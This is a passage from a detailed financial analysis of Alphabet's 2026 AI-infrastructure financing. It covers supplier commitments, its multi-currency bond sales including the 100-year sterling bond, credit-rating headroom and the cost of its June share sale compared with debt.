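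Alphabet partly owns at least one large customer. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's backlog at the end of September included a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The contract is only 3% of the backlog, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a company that Alphabet does not help fund.

The backlog also can't justify all of the capex, because Alphabet uses much of its computing power itself. On the July earnings call, management said that developing its most advanced AI came first, followed by Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, according to a summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). No customer has signed a contract for the computing power Alphabet uses itself, so investors have to trust that it will pay off through advertising, subscriptions and future products.

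### More than a trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet can change its capex forecast much more easily than it can get out of its contracts with suppliers. It reported $1.08 trillion in commitments at the end of September, a total that covers very different kinds of obligations. Rijo takes this figure from Alphabet's October filing, and the June figures come from the company's previous filing.

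| Billions of dollars | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Leases that have not started | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Backstops and guarantees for other companies, at most | 51.4 | 98.5 |

The purchase commitments and the leases that have not started make up $1.055 trillion of the $1.08 trillion. The remaining $25 billion or so is probably rent on property that Alphabet already leases, which came to $24.2 billion at the end of June. The total doesn't seem to include the backstops, since they would raise it to more than $1.15 trillion.

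The purchase commitments are mainly for chips, servers and other equipment, along with energy and video rights. Alphabet expects to complete most of the long-term supply contracts by 2030, although some of the energy contracts run until 2054. Adding these commitments to the capex forecasts would count much of the money twice, because it will become capex when the equipment arrives and Alphabet pays for it. Spread evenly through 2030, $924 billion comes to almost $220 billion a year, slightly more than Alphabet plans to spend on capex in 2026. Alphabet has therefore committed itself to something like its current rate of spending for several years, even if demand for AI disappoints.

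These commitments grew by nearly $500 billion between the end of March and the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026). The latest quarterly filing available to investors on 1 June therefore showed a little over $300 billion. When Alphabet's managers decided to sell shares, they presumably knew that much larger contracts were coming or had already signed some of them. If so, they were preparing for bills far larger than the 2026 capex forecast suggested.

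The leases are mostly for data centers that will open between 2026 and 2031, and they can last up to 26 years. They are much like debt, because Alphabet will owe the rent whether or not it needs the space.

With a backstop, Alphabet promises to step in if another company fails to pay, for example if a data center's tenant can't afford the rent. Alphabet may then take over the lease and use the building itself or find another tenant. It will probably never have to pay most of the $98.5 billion. But tenants are most likely to fail if demand for AI computing collapses, and Alphabet would then have little use for the extra buildings and trouble finding new tenants. Its own customers might stop paying too. Alphabet told investors in its July filing that it could be left with excess capacity and unpaid bills.

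## How much had Alphabet already borrowed, and why would anyone lend for 100 years?

Alphabet owed just over $100 billion when it sold shares in June 2026, and it had borrowed most of that in little more than a year. Its best-known bond was one of the smallest, a £1 billion issue that it doesn't have to repay until 2126. Nearly all of that bond's value to lenders came from interest due in the first few decades, so lending to a technology company for a century was less risky than it sounds.

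### From $11 billion of old bonds to $100 billion

Alphabet rarely sold bonds before 2025. At the end of 2025, only $11.0 billion of its bonds dated from earlier sales, in 2016 and 2020. The table lists the bonds it sold from 2025 until the share sale.

| Sale | Amount | In dollars, roughly | Repayment due | Coupons | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and November 2025, US dollars | $5.0 billion and $17.5 billion | $22.5 billion | 2028–2075 | 3.88–5.70% | – |
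| Spring 2025, euros | €6.75 billion | $7.8 billion | 2029–2054 | 2.50–4.00% | – |
| November 2025, euros | €6.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 2028–2064 | 2.38–4.38% | – |
| February 2026, US dollars | $20 billion | $20 billion | 2029–2066 | 3.70–5.75% | Over $100 billion |
| February 2026, sterling | £5.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 2029–2126 | 4.13–6.13% | Just under £30 billion |
| February 2026, Swiss francs | CHF 3.055 billion | $3.8 billion | 2029–2051 | 0.43–1.87% | – |
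| May 2026, euros | €9 billion | $10.4 billion | 2030–2063 | 3.20–4.80% | – |
| May 2026, Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | $6 billion | 2031–2056 | 3.65–5.00% | – |
| May 2026, yen | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 2029–2066 | 1.97–4.60% | – |

The spring 2025 amounts are the year's totals minus the November sales. Companies don't report orders in their filings, so the last column relies on press reports of the February sales.

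The table uses the sums of the individual bonds, so two of its May totals differ from the ones Alphabet published. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the euro and Canadian sales gives a Canadian total of C$9.5 billion, but the four bonds it lists add up to C$8.5 billion. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) from ten days later gives a total of ¥576.9 billion for the company's first yen sale, but the seven bonds add up to ¥576.5 billion.

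The face value of Alphabet's long-term debt grew from $49.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $80.3 billion at the end of March. The $81 billion it quoted to investors presumably includes some short-term bank borrowing. The May sales added about $20 billion, so the debt had doubled in five months.

Alphabet could still easily pay the interest on its debt. The interest came to about $800 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $113 million a year earlier, counting the part that Alphabet added to the cost of its buildings instead of deducting from profit. In the same quarter, Alphabet earned $1.4 billion of interest on its cash and securities.

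### Almost $32 billion in two days

Alphabet planned to borrow about $15 billion in dollars on Monday 9 February and borrowed $20 billion that day, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). On Tuesday it sold its first bonds in sterling and Swiss francs. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) reported that both were the largest corporate bond sales ever in their markets and brought the total to almost $32 billion in under 24 hours. Alphabet's accounts show $31.4 billion of cash from new debt in the quarter, after costs.

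Lenders charged Alphabet only a little more on the dollar bonds than they would have charged the US government for the same periods. MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a market bulletin, lists the difference as 0.27 percentage points on the three-year bond, rising to 0.95 points on the 40-year one. Across the whole $20 billion, Alphabet agreed to pay about $123 million a year extra.

The order figures are less impressive than they look, because investors who expect to get only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more. When the British government sold £4.25 billion of 30-year bonds in September 2026, it received £87.2 billion of orders, more than 20 times the amount on offer, and still paid 5.82%, the highest yield at any such sale since records began in 1998, according to Business Quarter's *UK gilt sale locks in record yield* (2026). A borrower can therefore attract far more orders than it needs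 and still have to pay a high interest rate.

### The century bond

Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds and received £9.5 billion of orders, according to City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*. *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* (Abdullahi, 2026) had earlier reported an expected sale of £750 million, with £5.75 billion of orders. The coupon is 6.125%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances*, so Alphabet pays £61.25 million in interest a year, or about £6.1 billion over the century.

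Press reports disagree about how much more the century bond yielded than gilts (British government bonds). City AM put the spread at 0.7 percentage points above the 30-year gilt, while Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) put it at 1.2 points above gilts without naming a maturity. Both may be right, because gilts of different maturities and coupons have different yields. The century bond yielded a little over 6.1%, so the City AM figure implies a gilt yielding about 5.4% and the Semafor figure implies one yielding about 4.9%.

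No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997, according to London Stock Exchange Group data cited in RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges*. Motorola was then one of the largest mobile phone companies. It later broke up, and Google bought the phone division in 2012, but the remaining company, Motorola Solutions, kept paying interest on the bond. J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, also sold a 100-year bond in 1997 and went bankrupt 23 years later.

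### What £100 of the bond is made of

Money due in 100 years is worth very little today. At 6.125% a year, £1 grows to about £382 in a century. A lender who wants that return should pay £100 ÷ 1.06125¹⁰⁰, or about 26p, for the right to receive £100 in 2126. The promise to repay the whole £1 billion bond was worth £2.6 million.

The lender pays the rest of the price for the interest. The next table assumes the lender pays £100, receives £6.125 a year and discounts every payment at 6.125%.

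| Payment | Value today | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, years 1–10 | £44.81 | £44.81 |
| Interest, years 11–20 | £24.73 | £69.55 |
| Interest, years 21–30 | £13.65 | £83.19 |
| Interest, years 31–50 | £11.69 | £94.88 |
| Interest, years 51–100 | £4.86 | £99.74 |
| Repayment in 2126 | £0.26 | £100.00 |

The buyers could earn a good return even if Alphabet didn't survive for a century. If it paid its interest for 50 years and then collapsed, leaving nothing for its lenders, they would still have earned about 5.75% a year instead of 6.125%. If it collapsed after 30 years, they would have earned about 4.5%, and after 20 years about 2%. The loss would be disastrous only if Alphabet collapsed early. After ten years, for example, lenders would have received £61 for every £100 they lent.

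Even these figures are too pessimistic, because lenders usually recover something from a bankrupt company. The century bond also ranks equally with Alphabet's other senior bonds, so its holders would have the same claim in a bankruptcy as people who had lent for three years.

Buyers of the century bond are therefore betting mostly on the next three decades, much like buyers of Alphabet's 30-year bonds. The main difference is that a 30-year bond repays £100 in 2056, while the century bond pays another 70 years of interest and then the £100. At 6.125%, either set of payments is worth £16.81 today, but the century bond's payments depend on Alphabet for much longer. Alphabet pays only a little extra for the longer loan. Its sterling bond due in 2058 has a coupon of 5.875%, so the century lenders get another quarter of a percentage point, or £2.5 million a year on £1 billion.

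Interest rates are a more immediate risk to the lenders than Alphabet's death. When market yields rise, an old bond with a fixed coupon becomes less attractive and its price falls. Duration measures how strongly. It is roughly the percentage by which the price falls when the yield rises by one percentage point. For a bond that sells at face value and pays interest once a year, the formula is:

duration = (1 − (1 + y)⁻ⁿ) ÷ y

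Here y is the yield and n is the number of years. At a yield of 6.125%, the duration is 16.3 for a 100-year bond and 13.6 for a 30-year bond. The extra 70 years add less than three to the duration because the payments in those years are worth so little today.

| Change in yield | Price of the 100-year bond | Price of a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Up one point, to 7.125% | £86 | £88 |
| No change | £100 | £100 |
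| Down one point, to 5.125% | £119 | £115 |

A low coupon makes a far bigger difference. Austria borrowed €3.5 billion for 100 years in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%, and by the same formula that bond's duration at issue was more than 40. By February 2026 its yield had risen to 3.68% and its price had fallen to 58.60 per 100 of face value, according to GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026). An equal rise of about 1.6 points would lower the price of Alphabet's bond by roughly a fifth.

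### Who wants to lend for so long?

The main buyers of 100-year bonds are pension funds and insurers, which have promised to pay people incomes for decades. A £100,000 minimum investment kept most ordinary savers out.

A falling interest rate can hurt a pension fund badly. If rates fell by one point, a fund that had promised payments worth £1 billion at current rates, with a duration of 16, would need about £1.16 billion today to make the same payments, because its savings would grow more slowly. If it had put its £1 billion into five-year bonds, they would gain only about 4%, leaving the fund about £120 million short. Bonds with a duration of 16 would have risen in price by about as much as the cost of its promises.

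A 30-year bond also provides most of this matching, so matching alone hardly explains £9.5 billion of orders. The century bond pays slightly more, and its holder doesn't have to reinvest the money in 2056, when interest rates may be much lower. Some buyers probably had a shorter horizon. GlobalCapital suggested that they were hoping for a trading profit, and quoted a banker who complained that buyers of Austria's century bond knew they wouldn't be around to face the consequences.

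Sterling suited Alphabet because Britain has many such lenders and too few long corporate bonds to meet their demand. An analyst quoted in MoneyWeek's *Alphabet 'is planning a 100-year bond'* described sterling as one of the few markets where bonds of 50 to 100 years reliably find buyers. Even so, only Oxford University, the Wellcome Trust and the French energy company EDF had sold 100-year sterling bonds before. Nick Hayes, a bond manager at AXA IM, told City AM that the £30 billion of orders for Alphabet's five sterling bonds exceeded the total value of senior sterling bonds that companies sold in 2025.

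Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, called demand for the century bond solid rather than exceptional, because the bond was not trading at a notable premium after the sale. If investors had really wanted nine times as much of it as Alphabet sold, those who missed out should have pushed the price up.

### Do century bonds appear at the top of a boom?

Some investors saw the bond as a sign that enthusiasm for AI had gone too far. Alex Ralph, a portfolio manager at Nedgroup Investments, said 100-year bonds tended to be sold near the top of a market, Abdullahi reported. Motorola sold its bond less than three years before the dot-com crash. GlobalCapital gave another example, Rabobank, a Dutch bank that had the highest possible credit rating when it sold a century bond in 2010 but lost that rating at one agency in November 2011.

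The pattern is real but not very informative. A company can only sell a 100-year bond when lenders are confident, and confident periods always end. The examples also went wrong in different ways, if at all. Austria's bond lost over 40% of its value because interest rates rose, while Austria itself remained a good borrower. Rabobank's rating fell, which is much less serious than a default. The pattern is also a poor guide to timing. An investor who had sold technology shares when Motorola borrowed in 1997 would have missed most of the boom.

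Richard Carter, head of fixed income research at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, accepted that the sale fitted a pattern of very heavy borrowing for AI, but he saw very little sign that the market for bonds of highly rated companies was struggling to absorb it. GlobalCapital pointed out that most century bonds date from periods of very low interest rates, when investors were desperate for yield, while Alphabet's lenders were getting more than 6%.

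The total amount of borrowing is better evidence for the critics than the 100-year bond. Morgan Stanley expected the big cloud companies to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, according to Abdullahi. If AI revenue disappoints, that borrowing will matter much more than a bond that makes up little more than 1% of Alphabet's debt.

### A bad first five months

Investors who bought the century bond in February, at slightly less than face value, have lost money. *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026) reported in July that the price had fallen by more than 7%. On 23 July it dropped below 90p per pound of face value for the first time, to 89.978p, according to TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔*. Five months of interest, about 2.7p, made up for only part of the loss.

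Lyon gives two reasons for the fall. War with Iran broke out in late February and raised fears of inflation, which pushed up government bond yields, especially in Britain because it imports so much energy. Investors had also become more doubtful about how much the big technology companies would earn from AI.

The war and inflation seem to have mattered more. At 89.978p the bond yields about 6.8%, roughly 0.7 percentage points more than in February. TMTPost put the highest spread since the sale at 1.398 points. If that uses the same benchmark as Semafor's figure of 1.2 points, lenders' doubts about Alphabet and its industry account for at most 0.2 points of the rise, and government bond yields for the rest. The price had probably not recovered much by September, when gilt yields reached a record.

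Alphabet loses nothing when the bond's price falls. It still pays £61.25 million a year in interest, almost £7 million less than it would pay on the same £1 billion borrowed at July's yield. The investors who lent in February bear the loss from higher interest rates, and part of the interest Alphabet pays them is compensation for taking that risk.

### Why six currencies?

By the end of May 2026 Alphabet had borrowed in dollars, euros, sterling, Swiss francs, Canadian dollars and yen. (It has since sold another $25 billion in dollars, according to Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*, and added two more currencies, as AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reported.)

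The simplest reason is that any group of lenders will hold only so much of one company's debt. Many funds cap how much they hold from a single borrower, and a company that keeps borrowing from the same investors usually has to offer them higher yields. A Swiss insurer that needs francs or a Japanese bank that needs yen may not buy dollar bonds at all, so borrowing from them leaves dollar investors able to lend the company more. Abdullahi quoted Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, who told Bloomberg that Alphabet was looking to reach every possible type of lender.

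Lenders in different countries also want different maturities. The sterling bonds run for 31 years on average, the February dollar bonds for 15 and the Swiss ones for 10. In Japan, about 80% of the money came from bonds due by 2033.

Borrowing in francs and yen saves less than the low coupons suggest. Alphabet's Swiss bonds pay 1.06% on average and its February dollar bonds 4.80%. But if Alphabet changes the francs into dollars to buy chips, it must buy francs back later. If the franc rises by 3.7% a year against the dollar, the saving disappears, and after ten years each franc of debt costs 44% more dollars to repay. Alphabet could fix the exchange rate in advance, but the cost of doing so normally reflects the same gap in interest rates.

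Borrowing in foreign currencies is less risky for Alphabet than for a company that earns only dollars. About half of its revenue comes from outside the United States, including $31.5 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first quarter of 2026. It can pay interest on euro bonds with euros from European advertisers. If the euro falls, those sales are worth fewer dollars, but Alphabet also owes fewer dollars on the bonds. The euro's fall in that quarter reduced the dollar value of its 2025 euro bonds by $320 million.

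Borrowing in euros had become more expensive by May. In November 2025 Alphabet sold six-year euro bonds with a coupon of 2.875%. Six months later it had to offer 3.45% for about the same maturity, and the coupon on bonds of about 19 years rose from 4.0% to 4.5%. Each new billion euros of debt therefore cost €5 million to €6 million more a year than in November, probably in large part because government bond yields had risen since the start of the war.

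## How much more could Alphabet have borrowed?

Alphabet could have borrowed and spent roughly $190 billion more in June 2026 before reaching the debt level at which S&P had said it might lower the company's credit rating. Selling $50 billion of bonds instead of shares would have kept Alphabet well below that level, and lenders would probably have bought the bonds. The limit starts to matter only in 2027, if capex reaches $300 billion and the rating agencies count Alphabet's future rent as debt.

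### Alphabet's credit ratings

S&P rated Alphabet AA+, its second-highest grade, and Moody's rated it Aa2, its third-highest. Both outlooks were stable, meaning that neither agency expected to change its rating over the next year or two. The table compares Alphabet's ratings with those of the other hyperscalers. The S&P grades come from The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* and predate a cut to Oracle's rating in July. The Moody's grades come from the agency's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, published in February 2026.

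| Company | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA, stable | Aaa, stable |
| Alphabet | AA+, stable | Aa2, stable |
| Amazon | AA, stable | A1, positive |
| Meta | AA−, stable | Aa3, stable |
| Oracle | BBB, negative | Baa2, negative |

According to S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025), net leverage of 1x would endanger Alphabet's rating. Net leverage is debt minus cash, divided by a year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). In April 2025 Alphabet had $95.3 billion of cash and $14 billion of debt, and S&P estimated that its net debt would have to rise by more than $200 billion to reach that threshold.

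Alphabet could also lose the rating without borrowing more. S&P Global Ratings' *Alphabet Inc* (2021) mentions a possible downgrade if regulation or competition weakened Alphabet's business. In 2025, S&P was still pointing to the US government's antitrust cases.

Moody's does not seem to have published a comparable limit for Alphabet. When Moody's affirmed the Aa2 rating in April 2025, Alphabet's debt was only 0.23 times its EBITDA, according to *Moody's affirms Alphabet's Aa2 rating, citing strong financial footing* (2025). By June 2026 the ratio was about 0.6, even without counting leases.

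Neither agency appears to have changed Alphabet's rating since the share sale or published a separate assessment of the sale. In August, S&P said Alphabet still had ample room before a downgrade because of its range of businesses and strong operating cash flow, the Italian news agency Radiocor reported. Nangle (2026) wrote in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* that Alphabet stood out among six companies for how much room it had. But Alphabet had already received its $50 billion from shareholders by then, so these comments slightly overstate the room it would have had without the sale.

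S&P has become more cautious about the industry as a whole. In October its top analyst for the sector, Mark Habib, saw no need to change any ratings but thought the companies probably had more AI-related liabilities than outsiders could see (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, Habib would reconsider the ratings if the spending came to look unsustainable, for instance because fierce competition was holding back revenue.

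### Where the limit lay on 1 June

Alphabet's EBITDA for the twelve months to March 2026 was about $160 billion, made up of some $138 billion of operating profit and $23 billion of depreciation. Including the money from its May bonds, it had about $147 billion of cash and securities and $101 billion of debt, so its cash exceeded its debt by $46 billion.

Alphabet could have used up that $46 billion and gone another $160 billion into debt, a total of $206 billion, before reaching S&P's threshold. S&P also counts leases as debt, and Alphabet already had roughly $17 billion of them, which leaves about $190 billion. The Information, a technology news site, used S&P's methodology to estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could each borrow close to $200 billion and keep their ratings.

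S&P's own figure may be somewhat higher. S&P normally doesn't subtract the cost of paying employees in shares when it calculates EBITDA, because the company pays no cash for it. Alphabet reported $14.7 billion of this cost in the first half of 2026, so not subtracting it would raise yearly EBITDA, and therefore the limit, by well over $20 billion.

Alphabet's balance sheet at the end of June overstates the resources it had to support more debt. It lists $242 billion of cash and marketable securities, almost double the figure six months earlier, but $94 billion of that was its stake in SpaceX, which it could not yet sell. A cautious rating agency would be unlikely to treat a large holding in one volatile company as equivalent to cash.

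### Bonds instead of shares

The next table shows Alphabet's position if it had raised the June money by selling bonds. The $50 billion is what it received from the share sale, and the $85 billion also includes the ATM program. The table assumes that the existing debt costs $4 billion a year in interest and that new bonds would carry 5% interest.

| Billions of dollars | Debt | Cash | Cash minus debt | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Yearly interest | EBITDA ÷ interest |
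|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the share sale | 101 | 147 | 46 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 40 |
| With $50 billion of new bonds | 151 | 197 | 46 | 0.94 | 6.5 | 25 |
| With $85 billion of new bonds | 186 | 232 | 46 | 1.16 | 8.3 | 19 |
| With $50 billion of new shares | 101 | 197 | 96 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 40 |

Borrowing adds equally to a company's cash and debt, so its net debt doesn't change until it spends the money. Alphabet could therefore have sold $85 billion of bonds on 1 June without moving closer to S&P's threshold that day. Its planned spending for the rest of 2026 would have left it with about $8 billion of net debt in December, or 0.05 times EBITDA.

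Alphabet could also have afforded the interest. Even with $85 billion of new bonds, its EBITDA would have been 19 times its interest bill. That ratio overstates how easily Alphabet could have paid, though, because EBITDA doesn't subtract spending on servers. Alphabet was about to spend more on servers and buildings than its business brought in, so it would have paid some of the interest from savings or further borrowing.

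### A $300 billion budget

Alphabet could reach the threshold in 2027. The next table starts from the $8 billion of net debt in December 2026 and adds the shortfall for 2027. It assumes that capex is $300 billion and that EBITDA grows as fast as operating cash flow. The last two columns subtract the $49 billion that Alphabet had left from the June sale after buying the capped call.

| Operating cash flow in 2027 | EBITDA | Net debt without the share sale | Net leverage | Net debt with the share sale | Net leverage |
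|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $174 billion | $160 billion | $175 billion | 1.09x | $126 billion | 0.79x |
| $200 billion | $184 billion | $149 billion | 0.81x | $100 billion | 0.54x |
| $230 billion | $211 billion | $119 billion | 0.56x | $70 billion | 0.33x |

Without the share sale, Alphabet would exceed the threshold only if its business stopped growing while it raised capex by more than half. That combination is unlikely, since a company with stagnant cash flow would probably cut its budget. With capex of $250 billion, net leverage would stay below 0.8x in all three cases, even without new shares.

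The figures are a little optimistic because they leave out further acquisitions and investments in other companies. Every $20 billion Alphabet spends on those adds about 0.1x.

### When rent counts as debt

Moody's adds leases to a company's debt when they begin, at a discounted value. At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than all the debt Moody's then counted for them. By July the total was above $820 billion, according to a report on Webull.

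When S&P cut Oracle's rating in July, it counted $260 billion of leases due to start over the next three fiscal years and $13 billion of purchase obligations, mostly for electricity, PPC Land reported.

If S&P treated Alphabet the same way, most of its $811 billion of purchase commitments would still not count as debt, because the capex forecasts already include them. The leases matter more. At the end of June, Alphabet had $85 billion of signed leases that had not begun. Spread over 20 years and discounted at 5%, that rent has a present value of about $53 billion.

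The table adds these obligations to the middle case above, with operating cash flow of $200 billion in 2027. Each row includes the obligations from the rows before it.

| What counts as debt at the end of 2027 | Without the share sale | With the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing minus cash | 0.81x | 0.54x |
| Existing leases, about $17 billion | 0.90x | 0.64x |
| Leases not yet begun, about $53 billion | 1.19x | 0.92x |
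| All backstops and guarantees, $51 billion | 1.47x | 1.20x |

If future leases are counted, Alphabet would be a little over the threshold without the June money and a little under it with the money. This is the strongest argument that Alphabet needed equity to protect its rating, but it depends on several harsh assumptions. Some of the leases don't begin until 2031, and by then the buildings should be earning money. S&P's usual treatment of share-based pay would also lower every figure in the table by about an eighth. However, Alphabet's leases not yet begun grew to $130.5 billion by the end of September, which would raise the figures.

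The last row is too strict because it assumes that Alphabet has to pay out on every guarantee. S&P judges guarantees case by case, according to The DESK, and the rating agencies don't always agree. Meta, for example, has leased a data center campus for an initial four years at a cost of $12.3 billion. If it leaves early, it may have to cover any shortfall between the property's value and a guaranteed amount, which starts at about $28 billion. Meta recorded no liability for this guarantee because it did not consider a payment probable. S&P also valued the guarantee at zero because an appraisal had put the property's value far above the guaranteed amount, IFR reported. But Moody's has said it may add such guarantees to debt if it thinks a company is likely to pay.

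According to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026), the five companies' leases, purchase commitments and guarantees outside their balance sheets rose from $350 billion in 2023 to about $2.8 trillion. Alphabet's own figures for the end of June total about a third of the $2.8 trillion.

Alphabet also had good reason to leave some of its borrowing capacity unused, because forecasts of AI spending have repeatedly been too low. S&P's report before the Oracle downgrade predicted that five companies would spend $1 trillion a year by 2029 and their cash flow would start to recover in 2027 or 2028. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicted $1.3 trillion by 2027, with no recovery until 2029. The newer forecast includes SpaceX, but one more company can't explain such a large change. S&P admitted that it had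 "underestimated the scale of the investments" at Oracle. If Alphabet had relied on a similar forecast and borrowed everything it could, it might have had to sell shares later, when investors were more worried.

### How much of the June sale counts as equity?

The $30.7 billion of ordinary shares that Alphabet sold in June is equity by any definition. The $19.25 billion of preferred stock is harder to classify because it pays a fixed dividend. Rating agencies usually treat a mixed security like this as all equity, half equity and half debt, or all debt, depending on how well it protects lenders if the company gets into trouble.

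Alphabet's preferred stock protects lenders well because the company can postpone the dividends and never has to repay the $19.25 billion. Alphabet includes the preferred stock in shareholders' equity. Oracle sold $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock in February 2026, and S&P cited the sale as one reason for lowering its forecast of Oracle's leverage.

S&P would therefore probably count most or all of Alphabet's preferred stock as equity. If an agency counted only half, it would treat about $40 billion of the money raised in June as equity and $10 billion as debt. That would add about 0.06x to Alphabet's leverage, so the classification matters much less than the capex forecast.

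Shares in the ATM program count fully as equity, but only once Alphabet sells them. The unused permission to sell $40 billion of shares doesn't reduce its debt, although it may reassure a rating agency that the company has another way to raise money.

### Was the bond market full?

A company with an excellent credit rating can still struggle to sell bonds if investors already own too many of them. The big technology companies issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, according to The DESK, and the US technology sector accounted for 19% of all borrowing by non-financial companies worldwide. Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) reported in May that Alphabet began offering its yen bonds while bankers were still finishing $17 billion of its other sales. By 7 July, four hyperscalers had sold about $194 billion of bonds in 2026.

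It is harder to say how much faster this was than in 2025, because estimates for that year differ. The DESK gives $70 billion, Morgan Stanley gives $165 billion, and Fortune (2026) gives $121 billion for the five largest companies, three times as much as in 2020. The sources presumably count different companies and kinds of debt, but borrowing was rising steeply by any of these figures.

The law sets some of the limits on how much a fund can lend to one company. In the United States, a fund that calls itself diversified generally can't put more than 5% of its assets into a single borrower, though a quarter of its portfolio is exempt. European retail funds face similar rules, and many managers set tighter limits of their own.

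Alphabet was far below the legal limits. On 1 June it had about $54 billion of dollar bonds, or around 0.7% of the roughly $8 trillion US market for highly rated corporate bonds. Another $50 billion would have raised its share to about 1.3%, and another $85 billion to about 1.7%. Funds that track a bond index would have had to buy many of the new bonds, because most indexes give more weight to companies with more debt.

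Other fund managers can choose not to buy. They may also worry about AI companies as a group, since the bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could all lose value if AI falls short of expectations. A manager who wants no more than 5% of a fund in such companies has less room for Alphabet's bonds after buying new ones from Amazon. These managers rarely refuse to buy a company's bonds altogether, but they ask for a higher yield.

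Lenders did not seem worried about Alphabet in February. They accepted yields less than one percentage point above those on US government debt, even for its 40-year bond. Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026) noted that the bonds lacked protections for buyers. Nervous lenders usually insist on such protections, which can include limits on the company's other borrowing.

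The spreads on Alphabet's new bonds are hard to compare between February and June because its May bonds were in euros, Canadian dollars and yen. Its euro coupons had risen since November, which suggests that borrowing had become more expensive for everyone, and perhaps a little more so for Alphabet.

Alphabet's August bond sale is the clearest evidence that it could have borrowed more in June. It sold about $25 billion of dollar bonds even after reporting negative free cash flow and raising its capex forecast again, although it had to offer investors noticeably better terms. Borrowing conditions were almost certainly easier in June. Selling all $50 billion in one day might have been difficult, but Alphabet had enough cash to spread the sales over the rest of the year.

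### The price of losing a grade

Losing one credit-rating grade would have cost Alphabet little in interest. Near the top of the rating scale, the yields on neighboring grades typically differ by perhaps 0.1 percentage points in calm markets and 0.25 in turbulent ones. On $50 billion of bonds, that difference would cost $50 million to $125 million a year.

| Extra yield after losing one grade | Yearly cost on $50 billion of new bonds | Yearly cost on all $151 billion of debt |
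|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | $50 million | $151 million |
| 25 basis points | $125 million | $378 million |

Alphabet would take decades to reach the full amounts in the last column, because its existing bonds have fixed coupons and a downgrade would affect only the bonds it sold afterward. Even $378 million is only about 0.2% of its yearly EBITDA.

Amazon shows that a company can borrow heavily with a lower credit rating than Alphabet's. S&P rates it one grade below Alphabet, and Moody's two. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in the summer of 2026, investors offered 2.5 times the money it wanted, according to FactSet (2026). Demand was weakening, as they had offered 3.2 times in March. Nangle thought that even a fall from AA into the A grades wouldn't be much of a disaster for Amazon.

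A downgrade would have cost Alphabet more if lenders had expected further downgrades. If that expectation had added 50 basis points to the interest rate on $150 billion of new borrowing in 2027, Alphabet would have paid an extra $750 million a year. Most of that increase would have come from lenders' loss of confidence in its AI spending rather than from the lower grade itself.

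## Was equity more expensive than debt?

By 2036 the June share sale will probably have cost Alphabet's old shareholders tens of billions of dollars more than bonds would have. Most of that extra cost compensates the new shareholders for sharing the risk that the AI spending fails. The old shareholders got nothing in return for the rest, which is at most about $0.5 billion a year in lost tax savings plus roughly $1 billion in fees and discounts. They may also have gained or lost several billion dollars if the market mispriced the shares.

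### A tie in the first year

Alphabet's ten-year dollar bonds paid 4.80% in February (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026) and 5.45% in August (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026), so 5% is a reasonable guess for June. At that rate, Alphabet would have paid $2.5 billion of interest a year on $50 billion of bonds. Interest is tax-deductible, so at the 19.1% tax rate Alphabet reported for the first half of 2026, the bonds would have cost $2.02 billion a year after tax.

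A bond sale of that size might have needed a higher rate. When Alphabet sold bonds in August, it at first offered buyers up to 0.4 percentage points more than its existing debt yielded, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. It didn't have to pay all of that. The yield on the longest bond fell from an initial 1.55 points above US government debt to a final 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). Paying the full 0.4 points on $50 billion would add only about $160 million a year after tax.

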